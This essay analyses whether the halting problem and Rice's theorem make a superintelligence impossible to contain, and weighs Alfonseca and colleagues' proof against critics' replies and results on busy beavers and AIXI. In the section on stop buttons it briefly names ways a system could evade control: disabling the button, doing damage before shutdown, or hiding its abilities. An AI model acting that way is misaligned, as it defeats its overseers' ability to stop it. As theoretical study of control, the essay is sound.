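# Does the halting problem make a general superintelligence impossible to control?

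## The halting problem and what it means to predict or control a program

The halting problem is the task of deciding, for any computer program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. No algorithm gets the answer right in every case, a result that grew out of Alan Turing's work in 1936. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) used this result to argue that containing a superintelligence, a machine far beyond the most gifted human minds, is impossible in principle. They reasoned that such a machine would have to be able to run any program, and that no procedure can tell, for all programs, which of them will harm people. Critics answer that the same reasoning would rule out reliable pocket calculators, and that researchers would do better to study the kinds of system that people are likely to build. Both sides accept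 the theorem but disagree about which questions it settles, and that is hard to judge without seeing how the proof works.

### Programs and Turing machines

A program is a finite list of instructions that a computer can carry out step by step without judgement. To prove something about all programs, mathematicians need a model of a computer that is simple enough to reason about. The standard model comes from *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936), which starts from a person working out a number on paper. A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states and a tape of squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol. The machine scans one square at a time. Its current state and the scanned symbol determine what it does next, which can include writing or erasing a symbol, moving one square left or right, and changing its state. The tape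 never runs out, so a Turing machine, unlike any real computer, has unlimited memory.

Turing's first example machine has only four states. It prints 0, moves two squares to the right, prints 1, moves two squares to the right, and repeats this forever. He then showed how to turn the instruction table of any such machine into a single whole number (47 digits long for this one). The whole subject depends on this coding, because once a program is a number, one program can take another as its input.

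Turing described a universal machine, which can compute whatever any other machine would have computed if that machine's description is placed at the start of its tape. Programmers call this ability "Turing-completeness", and ordinary programming languages have it. Universality therefore requires much less than intelligence does. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's later remark that a man with paper, pencil and rubber, under strict discipline, is in effect a universal machine.

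The halting problem is a result about Turing machines, and the usual reason for applying it to a future AI system is the Church–Turing thesis, the assumption that a Turing machine can carry out every procedure that a person could follow by rote. The thesis is not a theorem, because "by rote" has no formal definition, but the main rival models of computation have all turned out to be equivalent to Turing's. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) extends the reasoning to physical machines. It argues that an intelligent machine is a physical device, that a quantum computer could simulate any physical device that obeys quantum mechanics, and that an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer if it has enough time. If that holds, no machine, however intelligent, will ever compute something that a Turing machine cannot. The argument depends on current physics,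 but neither side of the control dispute relies much on that physics being wrong.

### Why no program can test every program for halting

The proof assumes that a perfect halting tester exists and then builds a program that the tester gets wrong. *Did Turing Prove the Undecidability of the Halting Problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) sets out the modern version as follows.

1. Suppose there is a program H, the tester. Given any program p and any input x, H always finishes, and it correctly answers either "halts" or "runs forever".
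2. Write a new program Q that contains H as a part. Given a program p, Q uses H to find out whether p would halt if p received its own text as input. If H answers "halts", Q enters an endless loop. If H answers "runs forever", Q stops at once.
3. Q is itself a program, so it can serve as its own input. Run Q on Q.
4. If Q halts, then H must have answered "runs forever" about exactly this case, and H was wrong. If Q runs forever, H must have answered "halts", and H was wrong again.
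5. By assumption H is never wrong. So there is no such H.

Computer scientists call a yes-or-no problem undecidable when, as here, no algorithm answers it correctly in finite time in every instance.

The proof shows that every tester fails on some program, which can differ from one tester to the next. It does not produce a program whose behaviour nobody can ever work out. Anyone who has a particular candidate for H can run it, look at its answer, and know that the program Q in step 4 will do the opposite. A different tester might classify this Q correctly, although it would fail on a Q of its own.

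The proof is not in Turing's 1936 paper, although textbooks usually credit it to that paper. As Hamkins and Nenu point out, the word "halt" does not occur there, and Turing designed his machines to print digits forever. He proved that it is undecidable whether a machine will keep printing digits forever, and used that result to prove the same about whether a machine will ever print a given symbol. The argument with the contrary program appears in a 1952 book by the logician Stephen Kleene, and the logician Martin Davis named the problem later that decade. Hamkins and Nenu still think it fair to give Turing qualified credit, because his printing problem is almost the same as the halting problem.

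The two problems are so close that they also make a good first example of a reduction, a method of proving one problem undecidable by using another that is already known to be. Suppose someone had a printing tester, a program that correctly answers, for every program, input and symbol, whether the program will ever print that symbol when run on that input. They could then make a copy of p that prints a star, a symbol p never uses, just before it halts. Run on x, the copy prints a star if and only if p halts on x, so they could learn whether p halts on x by asking the tester whether the copy ever prints a star. A printing tester could therefore be used as a halting tester, and since no halting tester can exist, no printing tester can either.

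A reduction proves that a new problem is undecidable by showing that solving it would also solve a problem already known to be undecidable. The reduction only has to edit the text of p, not run it.

### Rice's theorem

In the early 1950s Henry Gordon Rice proved that printing and halting are typical cases. His theorem concerns the function that a program computes, which pairs each input with the program's output and has no value for inputs on which the program never finishes. A property is trivial if every computable function has it or if none does. In Fox's statement of the theorem, a property of computable functions is decidable if and only if it is trivial.

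A reduction proves this too. For example, given any program p and input x, we can write a program t that takes a number n, runs p on x, discards the result, and returns n × n. If p halts on x, t squares its input; otherwise, t never returns anything. A program that could infallibly recognise squaring programs would therefore decide the halting problem. The same argument works for any property that some program has and a program that never returns anything lacks. If a program that never returns anything has the property, the argument applies to the opposite property instead.

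Two limits of Rice's theorem come up repeatedly in the debate over AI. The first is that it covers only what a program computes. It applies to a property only if any two programs that give the same outputs for the same inputs either both have the property or both lack it. It does not cover properties of the code itself, such as the number of states in a Turing machine, which is Fox's example. Some machines have exactly twelve states and others do not, so the property is nontrivial, yet anyone can decide it by counting. The theorem does not cover speed either, since a slow program and a fast one may compute the same function. Whether a program finishes within a thousand steps on a given input is decidable, because one can run it for a thousand steps and see whether it has stopped. Some properties outside the theorem's scope are undecidable for other reasons, but an argument that relies on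 Rice's theorem alone must show that the property in question, such as harmlessness, depends only on inputs and outputs.

The theorem also rules out only an algorithm that sorts all programs correctly, as Fox stresses. It can still be possible to prove that a particular program has the property. For example, a student can write a four-line program that squares its input and prove that it does, even though no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program squares its input.

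### What a checker can confirm, and what it must miss

If a program halts, anyone can confirm this by running it and waiting. If it never halts, waiting cannot settle the matter, because a program still running after a billion steps might stop at the next one. Even very small programs can run for a long time before halting. Alfonseca and colleagues cite a Turing machine with five working states and two symbols, which Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock discovered in 1989. Started on a blank tape, it halts after 47,176,870 steps, with no visible sign at forty million that it is close to halting.

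An observer who keeps records can detect some endless runs. If a machine returns to exactly the same configuration (its state, tape contents and position on the tape), it will repeat itself forever. Hamkins and Nenu locate the real difficulty in programs that run forever without repeating. One example is a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. It checks larger and larger numbers and never returns to an earlier configuration. It halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and mathematicians have been unable to settle that conjecture since the eighteenth century. A general halting tester would settle it mechanically, along with many other open problems.

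This asymmetry matters for safety because most safety claims have the form "the program will never do X". In a simple example, a program is safe if it never prints the symbol 0. A verifier inspects programs and certifies some of them as safe. It is sound if it never certifies an unsafe program, and complete if it certifies every safe one. A sound and complete verifier that always finished would decide the printing problem, so no such verifier exists.

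No verifier can certify every safe program and no unsafe one, even if it is allowed to run forever on the unsafe ones. If such a verifier existed, we could run it alongside the program it was inspecting, alternating one step of each. After finitely many steps, either the program would print a 0 or the verifier would certify that it never will. Running the two together would therefore decide the printing problem, which is impossible.

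A safety verifier has to give up some property, and it is nearly always completeness, which means that the verifier misses some safe programs. For example, a simple sound verifier could certify only programs whose code contains no instruction to print 0. It would wrongly reject programs that contain such an instruction but never reach it. Type checkers in many programming languages likewise reject some programs that would have run without error so that they can guarantee something about the ones they accept. A verifier that certifies nothing is also sound, so the usefulness of a sound verifier depends on which programs it rejects.

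### Four tasks that the debate runs together

Several terms in this dispute have more than one meaning. Prediction means correctly stating in advance some specified fact about what a system will do, and a general predictor would be a single algorithm that does this for every system. Control is the broadest term. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose framework Alfonseca and colleagues adopt, describes the control problem as a principal-agent problem in which people want to ensure that the superintelligence they have created acts in their interests. One approach is containment, which prevents the system from acting on the outside world in ways that would do harm. Another is alignment, which gives the system goals that people would endorse, so that less of its behavior needs to be restrained.

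Alfonseca and colleagues define containment more strictly. They call a machine containable if some strategy blocks its action whenever there is reason to predict harm and allows its action otherwise. Such a strategy therefore requires predicting harm. Keeping a machine in a sealed room with no outputs contains it in the everyday sense but does not meet this standard, because it also blocks harmless actions.

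With that in mind, "can people control it?" breaks up into at least these tasks:

- deciding, for every program, whether it is safe;
- deciding whether one given program is safe;
- building one program and knowing that it is safe;
- stopping a program while it runs.

Turing's theorem and the reductions that follow from it directly address only the task of deciding, for every possible program, whether it is safe. An inspector with this task would have to accept or reject any software submitted, without ever making a mistake or failing to reach a verdict. If safety is a property like halting or never printing 0, no machine of the kind Turing described can do this, however fast or intelligent it is.

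Whether one given program halts on one given input is always decidable in the technical sense. Suppose one algorithm answers "halts" to everything and another answers "runs forever" to everything. One of them is right about this case. That is no use to anyone who doesn't know which one, and finding out may take a hard proof, as with the Goldbach program, or may be beyond anyone's ability. But that difficulty is specific to the program and has to be shown from its details.

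Hamkins and Nenu note that the halting problem for even one fixed machine is as hard as the general problem if that machine is universal, because its input can contain any program. So if an AI system will run whatever code it receives, an inspector who must give a separate correct verdict for every possible input faces the same impossible task. The case for impossibility depends on this point, which is why Alfonseca and colleagues assume both that a superintelligence can simulate a universal machine and that its input may be as complex as the state of the world.

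Some questions about a universal system can still be answered. A programmer can take any program, universal or not, and replace each instruction to print 0 with an instruction to print some other symbol. A one-line proof shows that the new program never prints 0 on any input, yet it can do every computation the original could, with the answers written in a slightly different notation. People can therefore write as many powerful programs as they like that provably never print 0, even though no algorithm can recognise all the programs that never print it. Builders have this advantage over inspectors because they can choose to write a program that comes with a proof.

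Nobody knows how to remove harmful behavior from a program by editing its instructions one at a time, because harm does not correspond to a particular symbol on a tape. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers verify restricted classes of program for safety-critical uses such as train scheduling. They argue that this approach is no use for superintelligence, because a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need a Turing-complete language and the state of the world as its input. This claim about what useful systems must be like needs its own support, because it does not follow from Turing's theorem.

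Operators can stop a running program without predicting what it will do. A timer that cuts the power after a million steps works on every program, including those whose halting nobody can determine. In practice, a system could defeat a stop button by doing its damage before the cut-off, disabling the button, or behaving well enough that nobody thinks of pressing it. These are serious worries about capable systems, but they concern speed, security and human attention, and the undecidability of the halting problem has no bearing on them. Operators need prediction only if they want the button to act just before any harm and never otherwise, which is roughly what the strict definition of containment requires.

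## A proof that no procedure can decide which programs will harm people

Alfonseca and colleagues include exact prediction in their definition of containment. They posted the first version of their paper in July 2016, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published a revised version in January 2021. The proof is the same in both, but they claim a little less for it in the revised version. They called containment impossible in principle in the 2016 abstract, but limited this claim to "total containment" in the 2021 abstract and added a concession about approximate methods in the journal text.

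### What counts as containment

Alfonseca and colleagues define a superintelligent machine as a programmable machine with a program R. It receives the state of the world as an input D and acts on the world as a function of the output, R(D). R must also be able to simulate a universal Turing machine. The formal definition contains no measure of intelligence, so an ordinary laptop with a camera and a robot arm could satisfy it. Proving undecidability for a large class of machines does not prove it for a smaller class inside it, so the broad definition does not strengthen this theorem as a broad definition usually would. Even if no algorithm can decide which of all the machines that fit this definition will harm people, one might still be able to decide it for all the intelligent ones.

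Under the paper's definition of containable, a strategy blocks the machine when there is "a reason to predict" harm and otherwise lets it act. The proof turns this definition into two functions. Harm(R, D) returns TRUE if running R on D harms humans and FALSE if it does not. Control(R, D) calls Harm, disables the run if the answer is TRUE, and allows it if FALSE. The proof assumes for the sake of argument that people can write a perfectly reliable set of control strategies in a precise programming language. The paper never defines harm exactly, but the proof does not need a definition.

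The functions are stricter than the definition. An inspector who studied each program for an hour and blocked it if they found a reason to predict harm would arguably satisfy the definition, but would miss some slow dangers. The control function has to block exactly the runs that will in fact do harm.

It also has to allow every harmless run, so a version of Control that refused every run would fail, like the sealed room. That is a fair demand of a useful system, but it makes wrongly stopping a harmless run as much a failure as letting a harmful one through. A filter that stopped every harmful run and one harmless run in a thousand would fail the test, although most people would accept it as containment.

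### The program that harms people only if another program halts

According to Theorem 1, the harming problem, the task of computing Harm for every program and input, is undecidable. The proof uses a program called HaltHarm, which takes a Turing machine T and an input I and runs T on I. If that run ends, HaltHarm calls HarmHumans, a program that harms people and finishes in finite time.

1. Suppose some algorithm computes Harm(R, D) correctly, and in finite time, for every R and D.
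2. Take any Turing machine T and any input I, and use the algorithm to compute Harm with HaltHarm as the program and the pair (T, I) as its input.
3. T cannot hurt anyone by itself, because a Turing machine has no contact with the outside world. So HaltHarm does harm if and only if it gets as far as calling HarmHumans.
4. It gets that far if and only if T halts on I.
5. The algorithm therefore returns TRUE exactly when T halts on I, which makes it a halting tester. No halting tester exists, so no algorithm computes Harm.

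The proof is valid, and it doesn't require anyone to run HaltHarm, because the algorithm only has to decide whether HaltHarm would harm people. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, traces the core of the idea to Rice's work of 1953, and the squaring program that illustrates Rice's theorem has the same structure as HaltHarm. The proof uses no fact about harm except that HarmHumans causes it and T does not. If we replace HarmHumans with an instruction to ring a bell, we get a proof that no algorithm can decide which programs will ring a bell, which is why critics bring up pocket calculators.

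Before giving the proof, Alfonseca and colleagues claim that any harm checker must simulate the program it is checking. They reason that the checking must not itself harm anyone, so the checker has to run R(D) in isolation and see what happens. This does not follow, because a checker can also read the code. Suppose T's only instruction is to move right forever. Anyone who reads it can see that HaltHarm will never reach its second step, but a checker that only simulated the run would wait forever without finding out.

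Theorem 1 does not need the claim about simulation, since the proof covers every algorithm, however it works. The abstract does rely on it. According to the abstract, strict containment requires simulating a program that includes everything a universal machine can run, and such a simulation is impossible. But a universal machine can simulate any program, although simulation alone cannot confirm in finite time that a program that never halts will stay harmless.

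### From arbitrary programs to a superintelligence

Theorem 1 is about all programs, most of which have nothing to do with AI. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who is himself pessimistic about controlling advanced AI, writes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the authors do prove containment unsolvable, "but only for arbitrary programs". They were aware of the gap and tried to close it with Assumption 2, which has these parts:

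- R can simulate a universal Turing machine, because R and the state of the world are "arbitrarily complex";
- D includes every input that a universal Turing machine could run;
- the language of R contains at least one operation, HarmHumans, that harms people in a finite time.

They infer that a superintelligent machine is, for their purposes, a superset of the Turing machines. In Corollary 3, they state that the containment problem is incomputable, by which they mean that no single algorithm can solve every instance of it.

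The reason they give for universality is weak. A program can be universal without being complex. *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (Neary and Woods, 2011) describes a universal machine that the computer scientist Marvin Minsky found in 1962, which has 7 states and 4 symbols and so needs at most 28 entries in its instruction table. A gigantic table of stored answers, on the other hand, is complex but not universal. Also, "arbitrarily complex" can only describe a class of programs with no upper limit on size, whereas any actual machine runs one program of one size. Even so, the conclusion is plausible if we ignore limits on memory, because a system that could not follow written instructions one step at a time would hardly count as superintelligent, and following instructions is nearly all that universality requires.

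It is much less clear that a universal machine's computations would lead to harm in the way the proof needs. Consider a computer that runs any program it receives and shows the result on a screen in a locked room that nobody enters. It is universal but harms nobody, so a checker that always answers FALSE is always right about it. The proof applies to a particular machine only if, for every T and I, there is some input on which the machine does harm if and only if T halts on I. The obvious way for a machine to meet this condition is to obey the request "run T on I, and when it finishes, harm people". A machine that obeyed this would presumably also obey the shorter request "harm people", so we could tell that it was dangerous without using Turing's theorem.

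In a related criticism, CSER argued that engineers could in principle build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. The problems people want solved are not arbitrary, and a capable system would mostly run routines that are likely to finish and to help. CSER also argued that the paper's own example counts against it. A man with pencil and paper is a universal machine, but we don't call people unpredictable in principle, because they have reasons for choosing which procedures to carry out.

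I think that is logically right, because a system that can run every program doesn't have to run every program on request. But CSER did not describe how to build such a system, and restricting what a system runs seems harder if it writes its own programs. CSER also warned that complex programs can be unpredictable in practice and have unintended consequences.

The last step, from Theorem 1 to Corollary 3, assumes that Control decides before a run starts whether to allow it. Given that assumption, the step is sound, because anyone could use a working Control as a harm checker by seeing whether it allowed the run. The step does not cover a controller that lets a run begin and stops it just before the call to HarmHumans.

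### One program with unlimited inputs

The proof of Theorem 1 establishes something stronger than the theorem: there is one fixed program, HaltHarm, for which no algorithm can decide which inputs lead to harm. In step 2, the program is HaltHarm every time, and only its input changes. So it isn't enough to reply, as critics often do, that nobody needs to judge arbitrary programs or, in CSER's words, that "we are interested in studying particular programs."

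Alfonseca and colleagues do not point this out, and CSER's retelling obscures it. In the original proof, the harmful program receives the program being tested for halting as part of its input, so its own code stays the same. CSER instead writes the tested program into the harmful program's code, which makes a different harmful program for each program tested.

The same reasoning proves Hamkins and Nenu's point that halting is as hard to decide for one universal machine as for all machines. The lecture notes for Columbia University's *COMS W3261 CS Theory* use H(M) for the set of inputs on which a machine M halts. Let U be a universal machine. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains that in Turing's design, one part of the tape holds the instructions of another machine T, and another part holds a record of T's successive configurations. U repeatedly looks up the instruction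 that applies to the latest configuration and writes down the next configuration. We can arrange for U to halt if and only if T halts on its input I.

Suppose an algorithm could decide H(U), the set of inputs on which the single machine U halts. To learn whether any machine T halts on an input I, we could mechanically encode both in U's notation and ask the algorithm whether U halts on the result. That would give us a general halting tester, which cannot exist, so H(U) is undecidable. Even if we know everything about how U is built, we have no general method for telling which inputs make it halt.

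*Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007) explains that if the halting problem is decidable for all machines with a given number of states and symbols, none of them can be universal in the sense of halting exactly when the machine it simulates halts. *The 3x+1 Problem*, an annotated bibliography, reports that halting is decidable for machines with only one state or only one symbol, and for machines with three states and two symbols. It also reports that universal machines exist with five states and five symbols, or with nineteen states and two symbols. So undecidability appears in machines far smaller than any working software.

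Studying only one program therefore does not by itself make harm decidable. If that program is universal and tied to harm in the way HaltHarm is, no inspector can give a correct verdict on every possible input.

Those conditions exclude the machines that people would most like to build. If a machine does harm on only finitely many inputs, a checker with a list of those inputs can decide whether any given input leads to harm. If the machine never does harm, a checker that always answers FALSE is correct. The harming problem for one fixed machine can be undecidable only if the machine does harm on infinitely many inputs and no harm on infinitely many others.

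To know that they have built a safe machine, builders need a proof, or at least good evidence, that covers all inputs at once. No algorithm will find such a proof for every machine that is in fact safe. The fixed-program result rules out repairing a machine like HaltHarm, which will do harm on request at the end of any computation, with a filter that rejects all the harmful inputs and none of the harmless ones.

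### Error rates and busy beavers

In the 2021 version, Alfonseca and colleagues compare containment with checking source code for errors, another incomputable problem that matters in practice. Researchers have made progress on such problems by accepting approximate solutions. The authors conclude that, at best, we would face "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when deciding whether a machine is harmful.

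This is a large concession. If the error rate could be made as small as anyone liked, containment would be practically solved for many purposes. But Theorem 1 does not guarantee that it could. The theorem implies that any checker that always gives an answer must be wrong about infinitely many pairs of program and input, since we could correct a finite number of mistakes with a table. It does not establish what share of cases those mistakes make up, which depends on how we count programs. Even a low average error rate over all programs would not help much if the one program we cared about were among the exceptions.

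The error rate also combines two kinds of mistake, approving harmful runs and refusing harmless ones. A sound verifier makes only the second kind, so it can have a positive error rate and still never approve a harmful run. How often it refuses harmless runs depends on the verifier and the programs people give it.

To show how hard containment would be in practice, Alfonseca and colleagues use the busy beaver game, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. Among all the Turing machines with n states and two symbols that halt when started on a blank tape, a busy beaver is one that leaves the largest number of non-blank symbols. They replace the task of preventing harm with that of preventing a machine from being a busy beaver. In the 2016 version of their paper, an inspector must determine whether the machine will have written more than k symbols when it finishes, and prevent it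 from running if so.

The maximum is 1 symbol for one state, 4 for two, 6 for three and 13 for four. Marxen and Buntrock discovered a five-state machine that writes 4,098 symbols, and Alfonseca and colleagues cite a six-state machine that writes more than 10^18267. Neary and Woods note that the maximum number of symbols and the maximum number of steps both grow faster than any computable function.

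The link to the halting problem is easiest to see by counting steps. If an algorithm could compute, for every n, the maximum number of steps an n-state machine can take from a blank tape before halting, we could run any n-state machine from a blank tape for that many steps. Any machine still running after that would never halt.

Alfonseca and colleagues wrote in 2021 that nobody knew the exact Busy Beaver values for five or more states, and that about 40 five-state machines remained unresolved, but this is now out of date. An online collaboration had reduced the problem to about 30 machines by the time of *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number* (Xu, 2024), which proved that one of the two hardest never halts. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (bbchallenge Collaboration, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) then proved that the maximum for a five-state machine that halts is 47,176,870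 steps, the number reached by the 1989 champion. The contributors used general methods for large groups of machines and separate arguments for the difficult ones, and they checked the result with Coq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

This doesn't contradict Radó's theorem. As Alfonseca and colleagues explain, an incomputable problem can still be solved for a given n, but the algorithm needed must become more complex without limit as n grows. The new result also covers only runs that start from a blank tape. *The 3x+1 Problem* describes work on machines of the same size whose calculations resemble an open problem in arithmetic, which asks whether repeatedly halving a number when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, always leads to 1. It was not known whether these machines halt.

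Both sides of the control debate can cite this result. There are about 17 trillion possible instruction tables for a five-state, two-symbol machine, if we count each of the ten entries as either a halt or one of twenty ordinary instructions. In 2003, one researcher listed 43 machines that he could not settle. So nearly all small programs are easy to analyse, and researchers eventually settled even the hard ones with proofs specific to them. But the 2025 paper came 36 years after the discovery of the champion, even though the complete instructions for each machine fit on a postcard. Nobody designed the hard cases to resist analysis. That counts against CSER's remark that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle, although a program that is very hard to predict need not be unpredictable in principle.

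The paper also says it is reasonable to assume that judging whether a superintelligent machine is harmful would be harder than judging busy beavers, because the machine could have arbitrarily many states. But the number of states is a poor guide to how hard a machine is to analyse. A machine with a million states that writes out one fixed message and stops is easy to analyse, while some machines with five states took decades. The comparison would hold if people had to judge the hardest machine of each size, but engineers choose which machines to build.

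### How the result reached the public

When the journal version came out, the Max Planck Society, the German research organisation where two of the authors worked, announced it under the title *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*. According to the announcement, the team had shown that "it would be fundamentally impossible to control a super-intelligent AI". Further down, it made a much narrower claim, close to Corollary 3, that no single algorithm can determine whether an AI would harm the world. The title follows from that claim only if Assumption 2 holds and the only way to control a machine is to sort its harmful runs from its harmless ones perfectly and in advance. The announcement did not mention the possibility of a small error rate.

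It also quoted Iyad Rahwan, a co-author, who said that a containment algorithm could accidentally halt its own operations, and that people would then not know whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain the harmful AI. But an algorithm can easily signal that it has stopped. People could not know in general whether an analysis that is still running will ever finish.

The announcement repeated another claim from the paper, that people may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived. Alfonseca and colleagues derive this from Rice's theorem, which they say makes any non-trivial property of a Turing machine undecidable, and they give "display superintelligence" as an example. That is too broad, because the theorem does not cover speed, and nobody would consider a machine superintelligent if it took a billion years over each answer. The theorem also does not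 stop people from testing a particular machine on hard problems. They might be fooled for reasons unrelated to the theorem, for example because the machine hid its abilities.

Manuel Alfonseca, the paper's first author, stated the conclusion more carefully than the announcement did. In an email quoted in Synced's *Will Humans Be Able to Control Superintelligent AI?* (2021), he wrote that a superintelligence "can be controlled in some cases, but not all", and that the theorem will be just a theoretical exercise if nobody ever builds even an AI with human-level general intelligence. He and his coauthors note in the paper that people run billions of programs every day without any formal guarantee of safety, and are confident for practical purposes that none of them will start a nuclear war. They write that it is not obvious whether people could be equally confident about a superintelligence,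 and that computability theory cannot answer that question.

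## Predicting the answers of a system whose starting beliefs may be anything

The harming proof requires a machine that will run any program on request, and CSER replied that a capable system need not do so. A related argument avoids this requirement by considering an answering system, a program that takes yes-or-no questions and returns whichever answer it finds more probable. Such a system starts with a prior, the probabilities it assigns to hypotheses before seeing any evidence. If the prior may be anything, one of the hypotheses can refer to an arbitrary Turing machine, which rules out a general predictor of the system's answers.

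### A prior with a Turing machine inside it

Number the questions 1, 2, 3 and so on. Take any Turing machine T, started on a blank tape, and give the system a prior with two hypotheses:

- with probability 0.9, the right answer to question n is yes exactly if T halts within n steps;
- with probability 0.1, a fair coin toss settles each answer.

Suppose we now ask the system question n and give it no other evidence. If T halts within n steps, the system gives yes a probability of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, so it answers yes. If T is still running after n steps, the probability is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so it answers no.

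If T never halts, the system would answer no to every question. If T halts after k steps, the system would answer no to every question before the kth and yes from the kth on. It would therefore answer yes to some question if and only if T halts. Suppose a general predictor could determine from the description of any answering system, including its prior, whether the system would ever answer yes. We could then write any T into the prior and use the predictor to learn whether T halts. No algorithm can do that for every T, so no such predictor exists. This holds even if T starts on a blank tape, because we can write any input into T's instructions.

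If T is the five-state machine that Marxen and Buntrock found, the system answers no to the first 47,176,869 questions and yes to all later ones. Someone who tested it on the first forty million questions would probably conclude that it always answers no.

Any single answer is easy to predict by running T for n steps and checking whether it has stopped. Only the claim about all questions is undecidable, and, as with halting, no number of "no" answers can settle it.

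Requiring the system to answer every question quickly, as we might expect a useful one to, does not exclude the troublesome cases. The system above always answers, and for question n it only has to run T for n steps. If "quickly" means quickly for the length of the question, we can replace n in the first hypothesis with the number of characters in the question, and the argument still works. Limiting the predictor's task does help, because if only the first million questions matter, a predictor can work out a million answers.

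One fixed prior can produce the same difficulty, so the difficulty can remain even if people only need to predict the system they have, rather than a different system for each T. Suppose the questions have the form "does T halt within n steps?", for every T and n, and the prior gives 0.9 to the hypothesis that the right answer is the true one. No algorithm can then decide, for every T, whether the system would ever answer yes to a question about T. This prior isn't strange, since any well-informed system would give the same answers. The system's users can also predict that all of its answers will be correct, which is useful to know.

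### When even one answer is undecidable

The priors so far have been easy to compute. Suppose instead that the system must run T until T halts before it can compute its prior, which then gives yes a probability of 0.9 for every question. If T never halts, the system never answers anything. Predicting whether it will answer yes to question 1 now means solving the halting problem for T, and running a copy of the system does not help, because the copy may never finish either.

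Requiring the prior to be computable excludes this case, but a system could still have no general way to compute what it should conclude from an observation. In *On the computability of conditional probability*, Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010) constructed a pair of random numbers that a program can generate together. No program can compute the probabilities of the first number given the second, because those probabilities encode the halting problem. *An Application of Computable Distributions to the Semantics of Probabilistic Programs* (2018) gives the example as a short program.

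This difficulty comes from exact measurements on a continuous scale. If the evidence is a finite record with positive prior probability, updating only requires dividing one computable number by another. Ackerman and colleagues also proved that updating becomes computable when measurements contain independent, computable noise with a sufficiently smooth and bounded density. Measuring instruments are noisy, so this obstacle looks much easier to avoid than the first.

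### A system that contradicts its predictor

A predictor can also fail on a single answer because the system uses the predictor. Suppose someone offers a program P that always finishes and is meant to predict any system's answer to a question, given the question and a description of the system. We can build a system that contains P and a copy of its own description. Its prior gives 0.9 to the hypothesis that the right answer is the opposite of what P predicts for this very system, and 0.1 to a fair coin. The system runs P on itself, gives the opposite answer a probability of 0.95, and returns that answer, so P's prediction is wrong.

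This is the contrary program Q from the halting proof in a new setting, and it appears in several discussions of prediction. *Undecidability everywhere?* describes an agent that gives its own code to a prediction routine and then does the opposite of what the routine predicts. *Uncomputability and free will* (2012) uses a similar agent to argue that no general algorithm can predict what agents will do. Like the halting proof, this argument does not show that any particular agent is unpredictable.

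The contrary system is consistent with the earlier point that anyone can predict a single answer by running a copy of the system. If P works by running a copy, the copy runs P, which runs another copy, and so on without end, so the system never answers and P never finishes. A predictor can be right about every system that always answers or finish on every system, but not both.

In practice, a system can contradict a predictor only if it has the predictor's code or can see its published predictions. It also needs enough time to run the predictor and then act, so a predictor that is allowed to run for longer than the system can avoid being contradicted.

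The contradiction also weakens if predictions may be probabilities. Suppose the predictor outputs yes with probability p, and the system queries it once and outputs the opposite. The system then outputs yes with probability 1 − p, which matches the prediction if p is one half. *Computational Theory of Biological Function I* proves a more general version of this for SPITE, a program that is certain to halt and may query the predictor any number of times. Some predictor has an output that is statistically indistinguishable from SPITE's. But a 50% forecast is of little use to someone who needs to know which answer the system will give.

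### AIXI, an ideal agent that no one can build

One response is that nobody would choose such a prior, and a sensible system would consider every hypothesis and favour the simple ones. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior of this kind for predicting sequences of symbols. We pick a universal machine and give each L-bit program a weight of 2^-L, so every extra bit halves the weight. The probability of a sequence is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with it.

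Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, explain why no program can compute this prior. If a program could, we could also compute a sequence of 0s and 1s by always choosing the next symbol that has the lower probability under the prior, or either symbol if they are equally likely. Each symbol would have a probability of at most one half, so the first t symbols together would have a probability of at most 2^-t, which shrinks towards zero as t grows. But some program would compute this sequence, and the prior gives every program a fixed positive weight. The sequence's probability can never fall below that weight, so the prior cannot be computable. For any computable predictor, the same method produces a computable sequence that the predictor keeps getting wrong.

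AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, extends Solomonoff's idea from predicting to acting. In each cycle, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. AIXI gives a positive prior weight to every computable environment and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward when we average over all computable environments using AIXI's own prior, although AIXI does not earn the most in every environment.

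Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that AIXI is not computable for any choice of universal machine. Suppose some program computed AIXI's actions. An environment could then run that program, give no reward while the agent does what AIXI would do, and give a reward of 1 at every step after the agent first does something else. AIXI would learn that its current behaviour brings no reward. But because it assigned this environment some positive weight w at the start and has seen no evidence against it, it should expect a reward of at least w from deviating. AIXI's best action would therefore be to deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its best action.

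In the same paper, Leike and Hutter construct an environment that closely resembles the 0.9 example. It behaves normally until the agent has observed n symbols, consisting of a row of ones followed by a zero. One action then earns a reward of 1/2 at every later step. The other earns 1 at every later step if n belongs to a chosen set, and otherwise the environment stops producing anything. The chosen set can be the numbers of the Turing machines that halt. If the prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture of environments a weight of 1/8, the right action is better by at least 1/8. So even an agent that only has to come within 1/9 of the best possible value must choose correctly, and its choice reveals whether machine number n halts.

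With that prior, no algorithm can predict even one of AIXI's actions in every such situation. This has little bearing on systems that people could build, because an agent that acts this way is incomputable. Any system people build is a program, and anyone with a copy of it and its inputs can work out its next action, given enough time.

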